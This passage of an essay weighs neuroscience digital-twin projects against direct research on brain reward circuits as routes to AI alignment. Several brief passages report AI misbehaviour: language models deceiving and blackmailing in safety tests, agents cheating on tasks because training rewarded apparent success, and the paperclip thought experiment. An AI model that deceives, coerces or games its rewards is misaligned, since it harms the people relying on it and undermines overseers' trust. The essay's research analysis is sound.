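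Better electrodes and shared software would help too, but neither depends on starting with vision. Long-lasting implants developed for the hypothalamus would also be useful, and they would already suit the region where the drives are. Imaging is harder to adapt to deep regions because light doesn't travel far through brain tissue. Kasdin and colleagues had to implant an optical fiber to measure dopamine deep in the finch's brain.

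There isn't much dispute that the cortex is easier to understand than the hypothalamus and brainstem. Byrnes himself agrees, and he considers this bad news. Researchers already have good reasons to work on the easier problem, so a funder who cares about alignment may achieve more by paying for work on the harder one.

### Byrnes's argument about the order of discovery

Byrnes goes further. Because he fears that people will work out too soon how the cortex learns, he thinks that doing the easy part first could be harmful. He wants scientists to understand the drives in the hypothalamus and brainstem first, especially those behind human social instincts, and the cortex's learning algorithm second, ideally after a long gap. The dangerous period is the time when people could build such a learner but wouldn't know how to give it humane motives:

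gap = date we understand the drives − date we understand the learning algorithm

Suppose researchers would discover the learning algorithm in 2040 and the drives in 2050, a gap of 10 years. A project that brings the learning algorithm forward by two years and the drives by one would widen the gap to 11 years. A project that brings only the drives forward, by three years, would narrow it to 7. Byrnes also cares about the learning algorithm's date apart from the gap, since a later discovery would leave more time for alignment research.

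Defenders of twins can reply, with good reason, that a snapshot of trained responses should hardly affect the date that Byrnes worries about. According to the roadmap by Mineault and colleagues, he considers the adult learning subsystem far too complex to understand directly, and would study its learning algorithms and training data instead. But a model that reveals little about how the visual system learned its responses also reveals little about how an animal learns to value what it sees, which makes it a less useful first step.

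This excuse may not apply to future sensory models. The circuit that Gong and colleagues simulated includes a learning rule and helps explain where one kind of reward comes from, so work like theirs could bring both dates forward. Their rule only has to cancel a memorized song, which is far from a general learning algorithm, and I doubt it is dangerous. But the example shows why a reviewer has to apply Byrnes's argument to each proposal separately, not to sensory research as a whole.

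The other reply comes from Marblestone, who cautions that language models may be enough for general intelligence. If so, the order of discoveries in neuroscience would matter much less, since the transformer's design, as he notes in Asterisk, draws little on the brain. Byrnes expects language models to fall short and developers to end up building something more like the brain. His argument depends on that prediction, and the progress of language models so far counts against it.

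### Years for neuroscience, months for AI

AI is advancing so quickly that any long sequence of research stages is hard to defend. In 2024, Mineault and colleagues estimated that the number of neurons researchers can record at once doubles every 5.2 years with electrodes and every 1.6 years with imaging. They cited estimates that the computing power used for AI doubles every 6 to 10 months. If those rates have held for the two years since, the number of neurons researchers can record has grown by a factor of about 1.3 with electrodes and 2.4 with imaging, while AI computing power has grown by a factor of between 5 and 16.

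These numbers measure different things, and recording ten times as many neurons wouldn't give us ten times as much understanding. The roadmap's curves for twins imply that accuracy improves roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data, so recordings have to grow exponentially to keep it rising steadily. Mineault and colleagues think enough funding could cut the doubling time for electrodes to two years. AI may also speed up the analysis, but recording from an animal would still take time.

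Slow recording technology holds back research on motivation as well, so it isn't a reason to prefer one over the other. It is a reason not to do them one after the other. Say the sensory stage takes a years, and research on motivation takes b years if it starts now but only b′ years if it starts with finished sensory models. Waiting gets us there sooner only if

a + b′ < b

Suppose the sensory stage takes 4 years and the work on motivation takes 6. Waiting for the sensory stage would save time only if it cut the work on motivation to less than 2 years. A cut that large is unlikely, since reward research has come far without sensory work being finished first. If both projects start now, the motivation researchers can use the vision researchers' results as they appear.

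Money complicates this, because a funder may not be able to afford both. The sensory project then has to justify itself by what it saves the other, and a proposal should commit to milestones that would show whether it is doing so:

- **A core from a lower area saves recording time in a higher one.** Starting from a V1 core should cut the 26 hours projected for V4 substantially, perhaps by half, compared with starting from random weights. The next test would be an area that tracks value.
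- **The model predicts different responses to the same stimulus when the animal's state changes.** For a finch, that means singing versus listening. For a mouse, it means hungry versus fed.
- **The model improves a prediction about reward.** In new finches, a model of the auditory areas should predict the rise and fall of dopamine better than the acoustic features that Kasdin's team took from standard software. If it can't, researchers who study reward have little use for it.
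- **Somebody has agreed to take the second step.** The proposal should name the team, the region they will record and the date they will start, and that date shouldn't depend on finishing the twin.

The first two are realistic within a few years, since they mostly require new recordings and existing methods. The third is harder, but only the third would show that we had learned something about motivation from a sensory model that we couldn't have learned with less work. A project that reaches only the first may still be excellent vision research, and its funders should judge it as vision research.

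## Compare with research aimed directly at motivation

Several groups study motivation directly, so a funder who wants to understand how it arises in the brain doesn't have to start with the senses. Most of their results come from mice, and two of the most ambitious projects are still mostly plans, so this work deserves the same scrutiny as the twins.

### A model of aggression in the hypothalamus

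The closest thing to a digital twin of a drive comes from David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech. *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state* (Nair, Karigo and colleagues, 2023) describes a model fitted to recordings from a part of the male mouse's hypothalamus that helps produce attacks. Few of the neurons there fire in step with individual attacks, but the model revealed a slowly changing pattern of activity across the population that tracked the intensity of the aggression.

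The team calls this pattern an approximate line attractor. It works like a dimmer switch that stays roughly where you leave it. If brief pulses of input arrive every 20 seconds, and each adds 1 to the level of activity x, then

x after a pulse = 1 + e^(−20/τ) · (x after the previous pulse)

where τ measures how slowly activity fades. If τ is 100 seconds, about 82 percent of the activity survives until the next pulse, so the level climbs from 1 to 1.8 to 2.5. If τ is 5 seconds, almost nothing survives and each pulse brings the level back to about 1. (These values of τ are only for illustration.)

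Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, tested whether these hypothalamic neurons behave this way. The microscope they needed works only if the mouse's head is fixed, which prevents the mouse from fighting. But about 70 percent of the neurons that contribute to the slow pattern during a fight also contribute when the mouse watches other mice fight. The team therefore had nine mice watch an aggressive mouse attack submissive ones, and fitted the model to the neurons' activity.

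They then took the other mice away and used light to switch on five neurons that contributed strongly to the slow pattern, for two seconds at a time. In eight mice, the activity climbed with each of the first three pulses and then leveled off. It also rose in neurons the light hadn't targeted, so the cells seem to excite each other. In seven mice, switching on five neurons from a faster pattern produced bursts that soon died away. Switching on randomly chosen neurons affected neither pattern.

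The model correctly predicted what would happen when the experimenters interfered with the neurons, which is stronger evidence than a high prediction score. The mice's own movements, which make reward signals in visual cortex so hard to interpret, explained only a small part of the activity here. But stimulating the neurons didn't visibly change the mice's behavior. The evidence that such neurons can cause attacks comes from earlier work, in which reactivating cells that respond to watching a fight made mice aggressive.

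In *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor*, Liu, Nair and colleagues (2024), from the same laboratory, recorded hypothalamic neurons that control whether a female is receptive to mating. They again found a slowly rising pattern of activity that formed a line attractor.

These models capture how strong a drive is and how long it lasts, which a twin of V1 does not. But x measures how aggressive a mouse is, and it doesn't explain why an intruder provokes the mouse or what the mouse would do to avoid a fight. A complete account would also need to include the inputs that trigger the aggressive state and the circuits that turn it into action.

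### Inferring rewards from dopamine

Researchers might also infer what an animal finds rewarding from its dopamine signals or its behavior, without first understanding the circuit that calculates the reward. Mineault and colleagues discuss both approaches.

Dopamine neurons signal prediction errors, which can hide how large a reward was. In the earlier bread example, the reward is 8 and the learning rate is 0.5, so the animal's errors over successive pieces are 8, 4, 2, 1 and 0.5. Someone who starts recording at the third piece sees only 2, 1 and 0.5. A new snack with a reward of 2 would produce the same numbers, so even a perfect recording of these errors can't distinguish the two foods.

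In theory, withholding the third piece would solve the problem. An animal that expects 6 and gets nothing has an error of −6, while an animal that has never tasted the snack has an error of 0. But the finch experiments showed that real dopamine neurons reflect the size of a disappointment poorly, so the researcher might learn only that the animal expected something, not how much.

Even if researchers overcame this and the other obstacles described earlier, such as the differences among dopamine neurons, they would only have a list of how rewarding certain outcomes were. They would still need to find the rule that determines how rewarding an outcome is to predict the value of untested ones.

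### Inferring rewards from behavior

The other method, inverse reinforcement learning, starts from what an animal does and looks for a reward function that would make sense of it. In a common model of choice, the probability of choosing A over B is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(R_A − R_B)))

where R_A and R_B are the rewards and β measures how consistently the animal picks the better option. If a mouse picks A 73 percent of the time, β(R_A − R_B) is about 1. The mouse could be a careful chooser with a slight preference, with β at 1 and a difference of 1. It could equally be a careless chooser with a strong preference, with β at 0.1 and a difference of 10.

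The roadmap lists this dependence on assumptions about rationality among the method's main weaknesses. Many reward functions can explain the same behavior, and the method has mostly worked for problems with few possible situations, such as a mouse choosing between two pictures. A person deciding whether to forgive a friend has many more possible situations to consider.

Mineault and colleagues think combining the two methods could help. Suppose dopamine recordings indicate a reward of 8 for A and 3 for B. Then β must be 0.2, and the researcher can check whether that value also predicts the animal's other choices. As of 2024, studies had generally inferred the rewards from behavior alone and compared them with brain activity afterward, without using dopamine errors. Studies of people have mostly used gambling games that isolate a single mechanism, and these games are a poor way to learn how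 people value affection or fairness.

If reward inference worked, AI developers could use its results directly. Mineault and colleagues suggest screening the brain's rewards so that developers could copy the ones that support cooperation and leave out those behind aggression and the pursuit of power. They also think rewards that shrink as a need is met could make an AI system safer. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips turns the world into paperclips. It would have less reason to do so if each paperclip brought a smaller reward than the one before.

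### Wiring maps of five brains

The most expensive direct route with a published price is the one Marblestone and Payne propose in their essay for IFP. They want Congress to give the National Science Foundation $30 million a year for five years, $150 million in all, to map the complete wiring of five mammal brains. About $50 million would buy microscopes, robots and data storage, and the rest would run the project.

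They describe the five brains as five species, but there are really four, because two of the brains are a male and a female laboratory mouse. They chose the other three animals for their social lives:

- **Prairie voles** form monogamous pairs, which makes them an extreme contrast to mice.
- **Tree shrews** are closer relatives of primates and are highly territorial.
- **Naked mole-rats** live in colonies where most members help raise the offspring of a single breeding female. Marblestone and Payne hope that this unusual cooperation depends on a different way of designing rewards.

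In the first year, the team would release a pilot map of 10 cubic millimeters, about 2 percent of a mouse brain. By the end of the second year, it would release a map of a whole male mouse brain, with labels for cell types and neurotransmitters. The team would concentrate on labeling reward circuits in the third year. In the fourth, it would add the other three species and invite alignment researchers to search the maps for circuits that steer behavior. If funding began at the start of 2027, the first whole-brain map would be due at the end of 2028 and the full set by the end of 2031.

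That schedule is ambitious because it requires going from 2 percent of a mouse brain to all of it in a year. Marblestone and Payne say that new methods could soon bring the cost of one mouse brain down to about $30 million, and that later brains would cost less because the same equipment can process them. But a tree shrew's brain is several times as large as a mouse's, so it may not cost less.

A wiring map would be useful for finding out where to look. Mineault and colleagues suggest using one to identify which cortical areas send signals to dopamine neurons, since those areas might calculate learned rewards, as the finch's auditory areas do. But a map doesn't contain the reward function itself. Suppose a neuron that signals reward receives input from a neuron that detects food and another that detects hunger, and its activity is

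r = max(0, food + 0.5 · hunger − θ)

where food and hunger are each 0 or 1 and θ is the threshold that the total input has to exceed. If θ is 0.5, food produces a reward of 0.5 for a fed animal and 1 for a hungry one. If θ is 1, food is worth nothing to a fed animal and 0.5 to a hungry one. Both animals have the same wiring with the same connection strengths. The labels for cell type might narrow down the threshold, but someone would have to record from the neuron to be sure.

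The comparison between species has a weakness too. If the team maps one prairie vole and finds 1,000 connections that the other animals lack, some may relate to monogamy, some to digging or diet, and some only to that particular vole. In Asterisk, Marblestone suggests a better design, which is to compare related species with different social instincts. Meadow voles are close relatives of prairie voles but don't form lasting pairs, so they would make a better comparison than tree shrews. Mapping several animals of each species would also help, though it would cost more.

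### TRIBE v2 and the Stanford Digital Brain Project

Two recent projects model more of the human brain than sensory cortex. Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (March 2026) describes the company's model as a digital twin of human neural activity. Its dataset contains brain scans from 720 people. The main training used scans from 25 of them, and the tests used scans from the other 695.

*A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* reports that TRIBE v2 predicts activity below the cortex in the amygdala, hippocampus, thalamus, pallidum and three parts of the striatum. (The paper's list of eight "subcortical regions" also includes the lateral ventricles, which are fluid-filled cavities.) Byrnes expects to find his Thought Assessors in the striatum and amygdala, but he thinks the brain calculates its rewards in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which the model leaves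 out. The model's scores below the cortex are only a third to a half as high as its scores in the cortex.

TRIBE v2 doesn't model decisions. Meta's researchers acknowledge that it treats the brain as a "passive observer" and not as an agent that produces behavior. Its training data include recordings from people watching six seasons of *Friends* and several films, but its inputs don't include whether the viewer was hungry, lonely or bored. It can predict which areas respond more to sentences about emotional pain than to sentences about physical pain, but that doesn't explain why people mind either kind of pain.

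Stanford's project is larger and has barely begun. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that private donors are funding it and that the team wants to collect about 14,000 hours of imaging from roughly 100 people over five years. That's about 140 hours per person, twice as much as TRIBE v2 had for each of its four most heavily scanned people. *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* (Chan, 2026) reported on November 11 that the team was still waiting for ethics approval to recruit participants.

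The researchers will combine two kinds of scan. Magnetic resonance imaging with a powerful 7-tesla magnet locates activity to within about a millimeter, but it is slow. A wearable helmet that measures the brain's magnetic fields tracks activity millisecond by millisecond but locates it less precisely. These fields also fade with distance, so signals from deep in the brain are hard to detect outside the head.

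Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes the 7-tesla imaging as covering the entire brain, which would include the hypothalamus and brainstem. But millimeter resolution is coarse for these structures. Vinograd and colleagues found that the neurons behind the slow and fast patterns in the mouse hypothalamus were mixed together. If the neurons behind human drives are similarly mixed, a scanner would combine the activity of neurons that do quite different things into a single measurement.

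It is less certain whether the project will cover decisions. The institute plans ten experimental campaigns, each adding another mental function to the model. In the first, people will watch and listen to scenes, direct their attention, make judgments from memory and describe what they experienced. *Znanstveniki gradijo računalniški model človeških možganov*, a report in the Slovenian technology magazine Monitor, lists decision-making among the processes that the team will record over the five years. Even then, how much the recordings reveal about motivation will depend on what people are deciding. Judging whether they have seen a picture before, for example, reveals little about what they want.

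Dan Yamins told Chan that the team wants to predict where to intervene in a diseased brain to make it healthy, a goal that would set the project apart from most twins. A model that could do this for depression or addiction would have to capture a good deal about motivation, since both change what people want. But scans of people watching and remembering things may not be enough to train it, because they don't show how the brain responds to an intervention.

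### From mouse drives to human morality

A skeptic can object that research on mice, like sensory twins, models the wrong thing. Even a complete theory of aggression and mating in mice might explain very little about why people keep promises to strangers.

In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes replies that researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control aggression, and have had just as much success with parenting and other social behavior. He fully expects the same to be true of people. People probably do have such cells, since mammals share much of the hypothalamus, but that doesn't show how much of human morality comes from them.

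Mineault and colleagues describe earlier work on a "mammalian value system", which usefully treats human values as a combination of values that mammals share, the way people think, and the results of social and cultural evolution. Research on mice and voles can address only the first part. If Millidge is right that adults take most of their values from language and culture, that part is small, and Stanford's scans of people might teach us more than rodent research.

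Copying an animal's social instincts could also go wrong. Naked mole-rats cooperate closely within their colony, but they often attack members of other colonies. An engineer who borrowed their reward circuits might get an AI system loyal to its own group and hostile to everyone else. Someone has to decide which instincts are worth copying, and neuroscience can't settle that.

### Do theories of animal motivation apply to language models?

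Anyone who studies motivation for the sake of AI safety faces a more serious problem. Marblestone concedes in Asterisk that Byrnes's model has little to offer AI safety if language models are enough for general intelligence. The same limit applies to every project that looks for the brain's reward circuits. He adds that even a perfect understanding of how the brain steers itself might not carry over to a superintelligent AI.

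This is in tension with the essay he wrote with Payne, which cites deception and blackmail by language models in safety tests as a reason to map brains. If we can learn little about language models from brains, that misbehavior is a weak argument for spending $150 million on wiring maps.

In his revised series, Byrnes now holds that today's language models are not general intelligence. His test is whether a model could found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human help, and he thinks current models fall far short. He expects superintelligent AI that learns the way brains do to arrive in 5 to 25 years, though he admits it could come sooner or later.

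He also rejects the idea that progress in aligning language models makes his work unnecessary. He grants that these models can arguably follow instructions in a commonsense way, but he says this is because they learn overwhelmingly by imitating human text. An AI that learned mainly from rewards would be a very different kind of algorithm, so he thinks we can't infer how it would behave from the good behavior of language models. In effect, he agrees with Marblestone that his theory is about a different kind of AI.

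Developers now train language models with a lot of reinforcement learning as well as imitation, which blurs this division. That makes it harder for Byrnes to treat the models as mere imitators, but it makes his questions about rewards more relevant to them. The agents described earlier may cheat on their tasks partly because training rewarded results that looked like success.

A general principle taken from the brain, such as making rewards shrink as a need is met, could work in any system that learns from rewards, whereas the details of how Thought Assessors connect to the hypothalamus would be of little use in a system that has neither. Developers could test such a principle now by training two copies of a language model, one with ordinary rewards and one with rewards that level off, and comparing how often they cheat.

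That experiment wouldn't need any animals, and Byrnes would like to see more research like it. He has added "reward function design" to the research programs he recommends and gives it four stars out of five, or five if it focuses on alignment. He complains that the field has always cared more about how to maximize rewards than about what the rewards should be. He sees this work as a complement to neuroscience, but a funder with a limited budget might see it as a competitor, since training small AI systems costs far less than mapping five brains.

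### Three projects compared

The table applies the earlier checks to the 2025 mouse twin, the Stanford project and the five wiring maps. The entries for the Stanford project and the maps are predictions based on the projects' plans.

| Check | Mouse visual cortex twin | Stanford Digital Brain Project | Five wiring maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it learn to predict what the subject wants? | No. It predicts the activity of visual neurons and none of the mouse's choices. | Not at first. It will use behavior as well as scans, but the first tasks involve attention, memory and language. | No. A map by itself predicts neither activity nor choices. |
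| Do the data contain value signals? | Few, if any. The mice passively watched videos, and nobody varied their hunger. | Possibly. The scans cover regions that track value, and later tasks may include decisions. | No. Preserved tissue has no activity, so a map shows only the routes that signals could take. |
| Does it cover the regions that compute motivation? | No. It covers only visual areas. | Partly. The scans reach deep regions but blur neighboring neurons together. | Yes. Each map would include the hypothalamus and brainstem as well as the cortex. |
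| Do the findings carry over? | To the visual cortex of other mice, yes. Nobody has shown that they carry over to frontal areas. | Probably to other people, since the subjects are human and TRIBE v2 already predicts new people's scans. | Unknown. The maps would show what four species share, but none of them is human. |
| Does it help with robustness or interpretability? | A little. Neural data can make vision networks more robust, but adversarial training does most of the same job. | Unclear. Each measurement averages over many thousands of neurons, which gives an AI system less detail to imitate. | Perhaps with interpretability. Searching for reward circuits would be good practice, but a map doesn't show how neurons respond to altered images. |
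| Must it come first? | No. Research on reward advanced without it. | No. The team chose to begin with sights and sounds, and other groups can study motivation now. | No. Anderson's laboratory modeled aggression without a map, though one could show where to record next. |

The twin does worst on the checks that concern motivation, as the objection predicts, but neither alternative passes all of them. The wiring maps cover the right regions but don't record activity. The Stanford project records activity in the right species, but too coarsely to separate the circuits behind different drives. Recordings like those by Vinograd and colleagues capture the activity missing from the maps, and they have already produced results. For a funder who mainly wants to understand motivation, more experiments of that kind are probably the best use of the next few million dollars, especially if the animals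 also face real choices.

The Stanford team could improve its entry in the second row by scanning each of its 100 volunteers for an hour when hungry and an hour after a meal, while they choose between foods they will actually get to eat. This would take 200 hours, less than 2 percent of the planned total.
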